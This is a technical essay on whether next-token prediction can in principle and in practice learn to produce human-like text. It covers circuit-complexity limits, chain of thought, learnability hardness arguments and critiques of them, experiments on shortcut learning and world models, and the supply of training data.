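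The number of layers needed grows very slowly with the number of shuffles, though. If each round took three layers, a hundred layers would be enough for 33 rounds, which could handle more than eight billion shuffles. The theorem applies only to long enough inputs, and for this task the necessary length may be greater than anyone will ever use.

Merrill and Sabharwal list other problems that a single pass can't solve if TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems with fast algorithms. One is working out what follows from a list of rules such as "if A and B, then C". In the hardest cases, each conclusion depends on earlier ones, and no general shortcut is known. A model with a hundred layers might then manage only a few hundred steps. It can be hard to prove that a task is outside TC⁰, even when it seems sequential. For instance, *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications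 for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) leaves the question open for a task that involves working through a tree of prerequisite concepts.

### Writing down the intermediate steps

Merrill and Sabharwal's limit doesn't apply to a model that reads its own output. It can write down the order of the cups after each shuffle, and a single pass can then easily find the new order from just the latest order and the next shuffle. The same method works for any program. Fortnow notes that a very shallow circuit can compute the next state of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) from its current state, so a network can run the machine by writing out one state after another. A model can also write ordinary computer code and have another program run it.

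According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), the number of layers limits how many steps a transformer can do in sequence without a chain of thought, but with $T$ intermediate tokens it can do about $T$. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) gives limits on what a transformer can compute with particular numbers of intermediate tokens.

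| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems solvable with a working memory of about $\log n$ bits |
| About $n$ | Anything a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one reading, including the cups |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems with polynomial-time algorithms |
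| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports the result for a fixed power of $n$, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports the result for unlimited tokens. The second paper also cites lower bounds on how many intermediate tokens various standard algorithmic problems require. For many sequential problems, that number may have to grow in proportion to the length of the input.

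A model can also do more sequential work without writing more text. Looped transformers, for example, run the same layers several times before producing a token. According to results cited in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), they can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do with the same number of iterations. Next-token prediction therefore doesn't require a fixed amount of computation per token, although the usual design has this limit.

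None of this makes factoring easy, because no known method can factor large numbers in a polynomial number of steps. But a model can also use its chain of thought to store choices. Before writing any public text, it can pick two primes and multiply them in its hidden notes. It then publishes the product and copies the factors from its notes. The public text can then have the same distribution as the human writer's.

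Lin and colleagues proved that hidden notes written before the visible text can produce distributions that ordinary next-token models can't, while notes written after it add no power. Notes written first also make the log loss hard to calculate, because to find the probability of the visible text, we would have to add up the probabilities of all the notes that could have led to it. A model with hidden notes may therefore be able to write human-like text without anyone being able to calculate the next-token probabilities of that text.

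### Malach's theorem

Intermediate steps help even extremely simple models. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, studied linear predictors. These give each possible next token a score, which is a weighted sum of the earlier tokens, and write the token with the highest score. There is a separate set of weights for each position. Minsky and Papert's problem of telling whether exactly one of two bits $a$ and $b$ is 1 is too hard for a single linear rule, but two rules in sequence can solve it:

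$$c = 1 \text{ if } a + b \ge 1.5, \qquad d = 1 \text{ if } a + b - 2c \ge 0.5$$

The predictor first writes $c$, which is 1 only if both bits are 1, and then writes the answer $d$. If both bits are 1, the second sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so $d$ is 0. The method works because writing a token turns a sum into a 0 or 1 that later rules can use.

Malach's theorem extends this to any circuit of threshold gates. If a circuit with $T$ gates computes a function, some linear predictor computes it by writing at most $T$ tokens, one for each gate. Any program can be converted into a circuit whose size is polynomial in the program's running time, so a linear next-token predictor can compute anything an efficient program can.

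It can also learn to do so if the training data include every intermediate step. Each step is then an ordinary linear classification problem, for which there are fast algorithms. However, the steps have to be very accurate. Keeping the error rate of each step below 0.001% is enough to keep the chance of any mistake in 1,000 steps below 1%.

Length complexity is Malach's term for the number of intermediate tokens that a family of predictors needs. The standard example is finding whether an unknown subset of $n$ bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If the training data contain only the bits and the answer, methods like gradient descent need on the order of $2^n$ steps to learn the subset. If the data also include the right intermediate results, a linear predictor can learn the task with about $\log n$ intermediate tokens.

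More powerful predictors may need fewer tokens but be harder to train. Suppose the task is to find the parity (odd or even) of $n$ bits, and each token can give the parity of up to $k$ bits. The number of tokens needed is proportional to $n/k$, but the training time for gradient-like methods grows roughly as $(n/k)^k$. For 100 bits, ignoring constants, the training time is 2,500 when $k$ is 2 and ten billion when $k$ is 10.

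Malach also trained a network with 775 million parameters and no attention layers to multiply four-digit numbers, using examples that spelled out every step. It got 96.9% of the answers exactly right, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4 in an earlier study. The comparison is uneven because Malach's network was trained on three quarters of all possible pairs of numbers and used a tokenizer designed for multiplication. The result still shows how much detailed steps can help a simple network.

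### The steps that people leave out

Malach's training data contain every intermediate step, but most published writing does not. A newspaper may report the result of a calculation without showing the calculation, and a published proof leaves out the failed attempts that came before it. Malach acknowledges that data with long sequences of steps may be costly or impossible to obtain.

This is a problem for the original argument, which was about predicting the text that people publish. If an answer directly follows a question in that text, a perfect predictor must give the answer its right probability without writing out any working first. If the model does write out the working, its output no longer matches the published text. Hiding the working solves the mismatch, but people's hidden working isn't in the corpus, so the model can't learn from the corpus what its own should contain.

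Data that show the intermediate steps are much easier to learn from than data that give only inputs and outputs. Malach cites a classic result that no algorithm can efficiently learn every efficiently computable function from inputs and outputs alone. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) analyse both cases in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. They describe a simple family of predictors that can represent any computation and that a fast algorithm can learn when the steps are visible.

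Some of the corpus does include reasoning steps. Textbooks contain worked examples, programmers explain their code, and people on forums correct each other's reasoning. A model can learn methods from these and use them in its notes for other problems. Developers also train models by rewarding correct answers, which doesn't require human-written steps for every problem but goes beyond predicting human text.

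### When random digits are good enough

An efficient model that can't work out the hidden cause of a text has to treat the text as partly random, and in some cases as almost entirely random. Fortnow proved that if an efficient model predicts the $n$-bit output of a pseudorandom generator at least as well as coin flipping would, its distribution must be almost exactly that of coin flips. This applies to the best efficient model too, since coin flipping is itself an efficient model and the best one must do at least as well.

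For each string $x$, let $f(x)$ be the model's loss in bits minus $n$, which is the loss of coin flipping. The model does at least as well as coin flipping on the generator's output, so the average of $f$ over that output is zero or less. Over truly random strings, the average is the KL divergence between coin flips and the model, which is never negative. A fast program can compute $f$. If the two averages differed noticeably, that program could tell the generator's output from coin flips, which is impossible for a pseudorandom generator. Both averages must therefore be close to zero, and so must the divergence. (The proof requires that the model never give any string an absurdly small probability, but Fortnow shows that a slightly weaker result holds without this condition.)

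Suppose a pseudorandom generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits of text. The text's entropy is at most 256 bits, so the best efficient model has an excess loss of at least about 999,744 bits, or nearly one bit for each bit of text. An ideal judge could compare the text with the outputs of all $2^{256}$ seeds and would be fairly sure after about 260 bits whether it came from the generator. A judge with feasible computing power could read all million bits and still do no better than chance. A constant slowdown factor, like the one in the Direct Approach, can't describe the difference between these judges. The example also shows that a low excess loss is sufficient for indistinguishable text but not necessary when the judge's computing power is limited.

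A false factorisation is different because anyone can check it by multiplying the two numbers. Mazor and colleagues' text combines both cases. Its first part looks random, so a judge can't fault random digits in its place. Once the seed appears, the judge can run the generator and compare its output with the first part.

| Human text | What an efficient model without notes might write | What a judge with a computer can do |
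|---|---|---|
| Output of a pseudorandom generator | Random digits | Nothing better than guess |
| The generator's output, then its seed | Random digits, then a wrong seed | Run the generator on the seed |
| A product, then its prime factors | A product, then wrong factors | Multiply the factors |

### What this means for passing as human

A judge can detect a model's computational limits only if the text lets the judge check something the model couldn't work out. Much of what writers know never appears in their text in a form anyone could check. A diarist may have a detailed reason for writing about the garden on Tuesday, but if she never mentions it, a model can treat her choice of subject as random.

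Even when the reason for a passage appears later in the text, the model can often write the later part to fit what it has already written. A novelist usually decides who the murderer is before planting the clues, but a model without notes can plant clues that point to several people and choose among them in the last chapter. This may produce a worse novel, but finding a suspect who fits is not a hard computation like factoring. Cases are hard when a fitting continuation is easy to check but hard to find, such as the solution to a difficult puzzle or the proof of a new theorem. A model with hidden notes can handle many of these by working out the solution first, as the human writer did.

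Limits on all efficient computation also apply to people, unless human thought does something that no efficient program can. If Turing's interrogator sends a 600-digit product and asks for its factors, a person will fail, so a model can say it can't find them and still pass as a person. The interrogator would recognize the model if it confidently gave wrong factors, imitating documents whose writers already knew the right ones.

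The limits on a single pass are more useful to an interrogator. A person with pencil and paper can follow a few hundred logical steps, given enough time. A transformer that must answer immediately might fail, and the interrogator could repeat the test with new problems. If the transformer can write hidden notes first, it could follow the same steps as the person, so an objection based on TC⁰ applies only to models that must answer without such notes.

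## Can training find the predictor that the theorems say exists?

A network with the right weights can exist even if no one can find it. Cao and Vempala assumed that training reaches the lowest loss possible for each network size, and the universal approximation theorems don't involve training. Real training could fail to find the right predictor because the corpus contains too little information to identify it, because finding it takes too much computation, or because the training procedure arrives at a different one.

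A secret code shows how we can have enough data to determine a predictor but not enough computation to find it. Suppose a program uses a 256-bit key to turn each message into a single bit, and we see the messages and the bits but not the key. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so 276 examples are enough to determine the key, with about a one-in-a-million chance that any wrong key still fits. But if the code is secure, no known method finds the key much faster than trying all $2^{256}$ possibilities.

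The same gap exists for programs in general. There are fewer than $2^{K+1}$ programs of at most $K$ bits, and a program that is wrong more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time fits $m$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^m$. If some program of this size is always right, then

$$m = \frac{(K+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\eta)}{\epsilon}$$

examples are enough to ensure, with probability $1-\eta$, that every program that fits them all is wrong at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time. For $K = 10^{12}$ bits, roughly the size of a model with 70 billion parameters, and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about seven trillion examples. Corpora of 15 trillion tokens exist, so this isn't an absurd number. Finding the program by trying each one in turn, however, could take $2^{10^{12}}$ attempts.

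### The AI-by-Learning problem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that the computation is infeasible. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She can sample as many error-free pairs of a situation and a human behaviour as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

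Each situation $s$ is a string of $n$ bits, and each behaviour is a string from a finite set $B$. For each situation there is a smaller set $B_s$ of behaviours that a human might show. Dr. Ingenia must find a program of at most $K$ bits for an algorithm $A$ which, with probability at least $\delta(n)$ over the random sampling, satisfies

$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

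The fraction on the right is the success rate of picking behaviours at random. Both $\delta(n)$ and $\epsilon(n)$ can be small but must be non-negligible, meaning that for some constant $d$ they stay above $1/n^d$ once $n$ is large enough. This is a very weak requirement. If ten of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, random picking succeeds 1% of the time, and a method that reached a 2% success rate in one attempt out of a hundred could be good enough.

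Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human cognition is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. They even grant that this program can be fast, so any remaining difficulty must come from finding it.

### The Ingenia theorem

The proof starts from a more artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. We can sample pairs $(x,y)$, where $x$ has $n$ bits and $y$ has one, and somebody guarantees that one of two things is true. Either some fast program of at most $k$ bits always computes $y$ correctly from $x$, or no program of at most $k$ bits, however slow, is right with probability above

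$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{2^{\,n^{1-\gamma}}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $n = 1000$ and $\gamma = 1/2$, the extra term is about $3\times10^{-10}$. The task is to say which of the two is true.

Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that distinguishing perfect prediction from chance is NP-hard. A fast method for doing this would give a fast method for satisfiability and for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

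Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method that always meets her standard. We can use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance by treating $x$ as the situation and $y$ as the behaviour, and setting $K = k$. We run the method many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the one with the best score. If that program clearly beats chance, we answer that a perfect program exists.

This takes a manageable amount of computation. Suppose $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ are both 0.01. If a perfect program exists, 460 runs give a 99% chance that at least one produces a program that is right at least 51% of the time. Testing each program on 250,000 fresh samples reliably distinguishes 51% from 50%. If no good program exists, no program the method produces can do noticeably better than 50%, because the method can only produce programs of at most $k$ bits. So the fast learning method would solve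 an NP-hard problem quickly, which nearly all complexity theorists believe is impossible.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem. They argue from it that claims that human-level AI will inevitably arrive soon are false, and that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that doesn't capture human behaviour even approximately. They extend this conclusion to capacities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that engineers couldn't build a mind piece by piece, because if building the pieces and assembling them were both tractable, building the whole would be too. They say the impressive systems we already have look human in casual tests but fail rigorous ones.

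### Which distribution is hard to learn?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that the reduction works for one version of AI-by-Learning, but not for the version in the criticised paper's headline claim. That paper's informal discussion uses $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of human behaviour. In its proof, $\mathcal{D}$ can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from, and the appendix requires a method that learns every such distribution. A method that works on human behaviour might fail on the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the proof reaches no contradiction. So the theorem shows that no fast method learns all these distributions, which was already well known, but not whether human behaviour is one of the hard ones.

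Guerzhoy applies the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the label of the photograph", every step still goes through, and the conclusion becomes that no machine can learn to classify these images. Neural networks have been classifying them since 2012. The same proof would also apply to deciding whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which takes only addition, so it doesn't help to reply that the networks succeeded at an intractable task.

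I would add that language models already clear the theorem's bar on ordinary text by a wide margin.

 

For next-token prediction, the theorem's situations are prefixes and its behaviours are next tokens. On the Reddit stories that Zhong and colleagues used, Llama-3.3-70B had a loss of 2.56 nats per token, so a token sampled from it matches the human writer's at least $e^{-2.56}$, or 7.7%, of the time. Picking at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would match 0.001% of the time. This suggests that human text isn't one of the distributions on which learners can do no better than chance. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns arbitrary distributions and large $n$.

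Van Rooij and colleagues also say that such systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations. This can be true even of a very accurate system. About $10^{301}$ different situations can be encoded in 1,000 bits, so a system that errs on one in a million of them is still wrong in about $10^{295}$.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes its result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because its imagined engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has better conditions than any real engineer. Guerzhoy replies that the paper makes her task easier in some ways but harder in another, since she must handle every distribution instead of one, so the result isn't a bound on the real task.

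### Can the proof be repaired?

A repaired proof would have to show that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn, which would require a mathematical definition of human behaviour that nobody has. Guerzhoy points out that human behaviour is highly structured, which counts against the argument that it is so varied as to be almost arbitrary. For example, human chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs of natural scenes have regularities at every scale.

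Another approach is to look for a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can follow algorithms, so perhaps some of the data record the inputs and outputs of algorithms that no learner could work out. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is small. If they use pen and paper and the data include what they wrote, learning may become much easier. If the data leave it out, the task may be hard for an uninteresting reason, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret list of random digits. Perhaps people also only follow algorithms close to ones already published as computer code, which a learner could find in its training data.

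A proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Convolutional networks learn easily from photographs partly because their design suits images. Some design may suit human behaviour just as well, even if a blind search would never succeed. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that we will find such a design, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable.

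Van Rooij and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply. The closest thing to one is a point that, according to Guerzhoy, both their paper and van Rooij herself treat as significant: the proof only uses distributions that a fast program can sample from. He answers that this restriction excludes too little, because a fast program can easily produce strings that no human would ever write.

### No free lunch

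The "no free lunch" theorems seem to support pessimism about all learning. Suppose an unknown function assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight strings of three bits, and we have seen its value on six of them. Four functions fit what we have seen, one for each way of filling in the other two values. Whichever value we guess for a missing string, two of the four functions have that value and two don't. So if all functions are equally likely, every learner is right half the time, on average, on new inputs.

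The result depends entirely on the condition that all functions are equally likely, which means that coin flips decide the values. Almost no function chosen this way has a pattern to find. With 40-bit inputs, a function is a table of $2^{40} \approx 1.1\times10^{12}$ values, and fewer than one in $2^{90{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ of these functions has a program shorter than $10^{12}$ bits.

Solomonoff's predictor is consistent with the no free lunch theorem because it has no advantage on coin flips, which no predictor can guess better than chance, even though it eventually predicts well on text from any source that a program can simulate. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue similarly in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that a single learner biased toward simple explanations can do well on many different real problems, because real data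 are far more compressible than a random function.

### What cryptography rules out

Cryptographic results are harder to dismiss because the functions they use have short programs, as the secret code with the 256-bit key does. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that an efficient method for learning every small Boolean formula, every small finite automaton, or every small network of threshold gates with a fixed number of layers would break widely used encryption schemes. So if those schemes are secure, there are functions that a small neural network can compute but that no efficient method can learn from examples.

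These results still concern the worst case, since they rule out a method that works for every function in the class. The functions that defeat the learner come from a family designed, in effect, to hide its pattern. Guerzhoy compares this with satisfiability, which is NP-hard in general but easy when every clause has at most two parts. A formula isn't necessarily hard to solve just because it is an instance of a hard problem.

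Human text contains some encrypted messages and other scrambled strings that no efficient learner will predict. But a model can produce random characters in their place, and these are good enough, as they are for the output of a pseudorandom generator. Cryptographic hardness would be an argument against a model producing human-like text only if similar scrambling occurred in something that ordinary readers can check.

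### Did evolution solve the same problem?

In his later taxonomy of sceptical arguments, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. Physicalists believe that a physical process on Earth produced organisms that use language. Suppose that producing such organisms is computationally intractable if P ≠ NP (the standard conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly). Then either P = NP, or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, perhaps the only planet with observers among a vast number. Guerzhoy thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt the sceptic's assumption that P ≠ NP, as a minority of theorists already do.

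The argument requires evolution to obey the same limits as a computer, and at least two of Guerzhoy's opponents agree that it does. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, including van Rooij, 2020) treats evolution as a randomised search and argues that such a search can't do anything that tractable computation can't. The paper predates this dispute and criticises theories that treat thinking as easy because they assume evolution designed the mind to be efficient.

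They defined a general adaptation problem in which one is given a set of situations, possible actions and a score for each action in each situation, and must find a mind of a certain type whose average score is above a threshold. They proved that this is NP-hard for three types of mind that psychologists have proposed: a toolbox of simple rules of thumb, a large collection of specialised modules, and a mind that balances the quality of its decisions against the effort of thinking. The problem is tractable, however, for a mind that searches exhaustively for the best action. A short program can describe that search, so evolution could find it easily, but the mind would take far too long to decide anything.

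People evolved to make decisions even though the general problem has been proved NP-hard. Rich and colleagues suggest that the world may be "friendly", in that it tends to present tasks that can be solved. If we accept that explanation for evolution, it is difficult to reject it for machine learning. Evolution solved the case it faced despite the hardness of the general problem, so a similar proof can't show that engineers will fail on the case they face.

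Guerzhoy's argument is weaker against claims about learning from text, because producing something and learning to reproduce it are different tasks. A computer can pick a secret key and encrypt messages in a fraction of a second, but no efficient learner can reproduce its behaviour from examples. Evolution could have arrived at many other kinds of language, whereas a language model has to match the one we have. Evolution also drew on billions of years of trials in the world, which provide very different information from a fixed corpus.

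A related paper, *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, gives an example of the difference between a good rule existing and a process finding it. In an environment where famous competitors usually win, "bet on the famous one" is an excellent rule. The link between fame and winning explains why the rule works, but not how an adaptive process would find it.

Children are better evidence than evolution that language can be learned, since they learn to speak like the people around them within a few years. They start with whatever evolution gave them, but the human genome has only about three billion base pairs, or six billion bits, which limits how much of a language it could specify. Children don't learn from text alone, though, so their example doesn't show that a corpus is enough. It is therefore hard for a physicalist to argue that no feasible process could produce human language,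 but much easier to argue that gradient descent on text won't.

### The path-star graph

None of these general arguments shows what gradient descent does in practice. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) found a simple task on which it reliably fails. The task uses a star-shaped graph with a start node in the middle and several arms, each a chain of nodes with random labels. The prompt lists all the connections in a random order, then names the start node and the node at the end of one arm. The model has to write out the path between them.

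A person would begin at the goal and trace the arm back to the centre. Only the first step away from the centre requires this, since after that there is only one way to continue. But in training, the model is always given the correct path so far. It can therefore predict every later node by finding the current node in the list and copying the one connected to it, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a "Clever Hans" cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner.

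The cheat lets the model predict every node except the first, but leaves it with almost no help in learning that one. To choose the right arm of a star whose arms are four steps long, the model has to combine several lookups in a row. Getting only some of them right doesn't improve the prediction, so gradient descent can't learn the lookups one at a time. Both transformers and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, ended up choosing an arm at random, so with five arms they were right about one time in five. The test graphs were new but of exactly the same kind as the training graphs.

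The failure shows up in the loss, because guessing among five arms gives a loss of $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ nats at the first node, where a perfect predictor would have zero loss. So the result doesn't conflict with the chain-rule proof. A transformer that solves the task exists, but training doesn't find it. In a large corpus the extra loss would also be easy to overlook, because one such choice in every 10,000 tokens would add only 0.00016 nats per token.

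Something similar may happen with human writing. A published proof may open by defining a strange function whose purpose becomes clear only in the last step. Given the definition, the lines that follow are fairly predictable, and a model can learn to predict them without learning how anyone would come up with the function.

Small changes to the training can make the task learnable. If the model writes the path backwards from the goal, every step is a single lookup, and Bachmann and Nagarajan's models learned the task easily. Bachmann and Nagarajan also hid the correct path during training, so that the model had to predict all the nodes from the prompt. The nodes nearest the goal are then easy to predict, and learning them can help the model learn the rest. This worked on some graphs but not on the hardest.

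Later work has weakened the result further. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu and colleagues, 2024) solved the task with a model that reads text from both ends and predicts the next token and the previous one. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, traced the failure to excess supervision, which the model can satisfy with the shortcut, and found several ways for ordinary transformers to learn the task. He also found that the task is hard partly because it is so minimal that it contains no smaller problems to learn from. Natural text contains many smaller problems, so the failure may be less common there. A model that writes out a search before it answers can also avoid the problem, but it first has to learn to search.

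### Creative tasks

In a follow-up, *Roll the Dice & Look Before You Leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked at tasks with many right answers. In one of them, the model learns a graph of parents and children and then has to produce new groups of two siblings followed by their parent. The sensible approach is to choose a parent first and then two of its children. But the parent comes last in the text, so a next-token predictor can learn to infer the parent from the siblings without learning to plan the parent first, which would have made the siblings easy to choose. In other tasks, the model had to produce new structures, such as a set of connections that form a circle.

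The score was the share of outputs that were valid, different from each other and absent from the training data. Models that learned to predict several tokens at once did better than next-token predictors, as did diffusion models, which refine a whole text instead of writing it from left to right. Putting a random string at the start of each training example also helped. The model could then get its variety from the string, and in some cases always choosing the most likely token worked as well as sampling each token at random.

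The tasks were small and artificial, and the models were also small, with at most about two billion parameters. The experiments show that the order of the text can affect what a model learns from it, as we would expect from Lin and colleagues' results on hidden notes. They don't measure how much originality large models lose in this way.

### Taxi routes through an impossible city

A model can also predict well with an inaccurate representation of what it is predicting. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi journeys in Manhattan, each described only by its start, destination and turn-by-turn directions. Nearly every turn the trained models proposed was legal, and they nearly always found a valid route.

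Vafa and colleagues tested whether the models had learned the street map by comparing how they continued different partial routes. In any system with a definite state, that state determines which continuations are valid. Two partial routes that reach the same intersection and share a destination must therefore allow the same continuations, while routes that reach different intersections should allow different ones. A model trained on shortest routes passed the same-intersection test only about a tenth of the time. The map the researchers reconstructed from its answers contained streets that don't exist, some of them running over the top of others.

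When the researchers forced the model off its chosen route at 1% of turns, the errors cut its success rate from almost 100% to about two thirds.

Part of the explanation is that shortest routes seldom include wrong turns, so the training loss hardly constrains what the model does after one. Reizinger and colleagues' models were similarly unconstrained on prompts that broke the rules of their language. Models trained on random walks through the city, which include odd turns, had far more coherent maps and handled detours much better. So next-token prediction can produce a good map if the training data cover enough of the city. A judge would quickly notice the difference between the two kinds of model by closing a street, but would never notice it by reading only ordinary routes.

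### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) moved from maps to physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. Newton's law of gravity explains all of these orbits, so they tested whether the model had learned anything like it. They trained it a little further on examples of the force acting on a planet, then searched for a formula that matched the forces it predicted. They got a formula with one sine inside another rather than an inverse-square law, and a different sample of solar systems gave a different formula.

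Three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, also failed to recover the law from examples of forces, although it must have appeared many times in their training data. All three are now more than a year old, so this part of the result may not hold for current systems.

The main experiment tests what a network carries over to a new task. A model can predict an orbit by fitting an ellipse to it, as Kepler did before Newton was born, and using Newton's method instead doesn't lower the loss if Kepler's predicts equally well. The force test therefore doesn't prove that the model had learned nothing general about orbits.

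Ziming Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) supported this reading in *From Kepler to Newton*. They had the transformer predict positions as continuous numbers and trained it on slightly noisy histories, and it learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited it to the last few positions, too little of an orbit to fit a curve, it learned internal quantities that matched Newton's forces. This illustrates Guerzhoy's point about inductive bias. The network was still a general-purpose transformer, but modest changes determined which of two accurate solutions it learned.

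### Do networks prefer simple functions?

If training chose at random among all the functions that fit the data, it would almost never generalise, as the no-free-lunch theorem shows. *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studied small networks that take seven bits and return one. Random weights produced simple functions repeatedly, and a function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. There are $2^{128}$ (about $3\times10^{38}$) such functions, so if random weights picked among them evenly, we would not expect to see the same one twice. Solomonoff's predictor weights its programs in much the same way, although the study had to use a computable measure of complexity in place of Kolmogorov's.

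Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues found a similar preference in language models. Even a GPT-2 network with random, untrained weights gave higher probability to sequences with simple patterns.

Gradient descent also seems to learn simpler functions first. Guerzhoy cites a 2019 study by Kalimeris and colleagues in which networks learned increasingly complex functions as training went on. He suggests that comparing language models with simple counts of word sequences may be fair early in training but less fair later. It isn't clear, though, how much of the preference for simplicity comes from gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that they could guess small networks' weights at random until the networks fitted the data, and that these networks generalised about as well as trained ones. That would mean the preference comes mostly from the networks themselves.

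This evidence makes the learnability claim more plausible, because human text has a lot of structure and a learner that favours simple patterns will find much of it. But the same preference can lead the learner to the wrong function. In the path-star task, copying the next node from a list is much simpler than searching the graph, so the learner learns to copy first. After that, the remaining error gives it very little guidance towards learning to search.

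## Does human text contain enough information?

The prompts in the path-star task contained everything the models needed, and training still failed. Conversely, training might work perfectly on a corpus that is too small or leaves out something human writers draw on.

### How much text is there?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and the option of training on the same text more than once. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, gives a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Meta reported training Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025, including some written by other models. Most developers of the most capable models don't publish how many tokens they train on.

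*Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, by Kim, Kotha and colleagues, cites growth rates of 3% a year for web text and 300% a year for the computation that developers use for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict a corpus. At that rate, computation quadruples each year, and if developers split the increase evenly between parameters and data, they need twice as much text each year. Starting from 36 trillion tokens in 2025, they would need about 290 trillion in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock of human text between 2026 and 2032.

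### What limited text does to the loss

In the Chinchilla formula, $B/D^{\beta}$ is the part of the excess loss that comes from having only $D$ tokens of text, and a larger network doesn't reduce it. DeepMind's published values are $B = 410.7$ and $\beta = 0.28$. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues has $B = 2{,}085$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. If the formula's irreducible loss is the entropy of human text, we can use both sets of values to estimate the excess loss of a network of unlimited size trained on all 300 trillion tokens. The last column uses an excess loss of 0.0056 nats per token, which is the requirement for scientific papers at the midpoints of Epoch's guesses.

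| Fit | Excess loss with 300 trillion tokens | Tokens an ideal judge needs for 10 to 1 odds | Text needed for an excess loss of 0.0056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's | 0.036 nats per token | about 63 | 240,000 trillion tokens |
| Besiroglu and colleagues' | 0.011 nats per token | about 220 | 1,700 trillion tokens |

There isn't enough text on either fit, by a factor of 800 on the first and 6 on the second. I wouldn't put much weight on either number, because the calculation extrapolates the curve to 600 times the size of DeepMind's largest training set. The curve's general shape is more dependable. Halving the data term takes 12 times as much text on the first fit and 7 times as much on the second, and nobody has that much more text.

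### Trading computation for text

The formula describes one way of training, and developers with plenty of computation and little text could train differently. Kim and colleagues tested how much this could help. They used only 200 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount by current standards, and tried to get the lowest possible loss on new text, however much computation it took.

The usual methods are to train on the same text several times and to make the network larger. Both soon made results worse, because the networks began to memorise the training text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss was about 3.75 nats per token.

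The first improvement was much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that keeps pulling the parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily as the networks grew, following

$$L(N) = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

with $N$ in billions of parameters, so a network of unlimited size would reach 3.43. The second improvement was to train several networks separately and average their raw scores for each next token. With ever more networks of 300 million parameters, the loss would approach 3.34, which is lower than any single network could reach. One explanation that Kim and colleagues cite is that text often contains several clues to the same answer, and each network tends to pick up only one of them. Ever more networks of ever larger size would reach 3.17.

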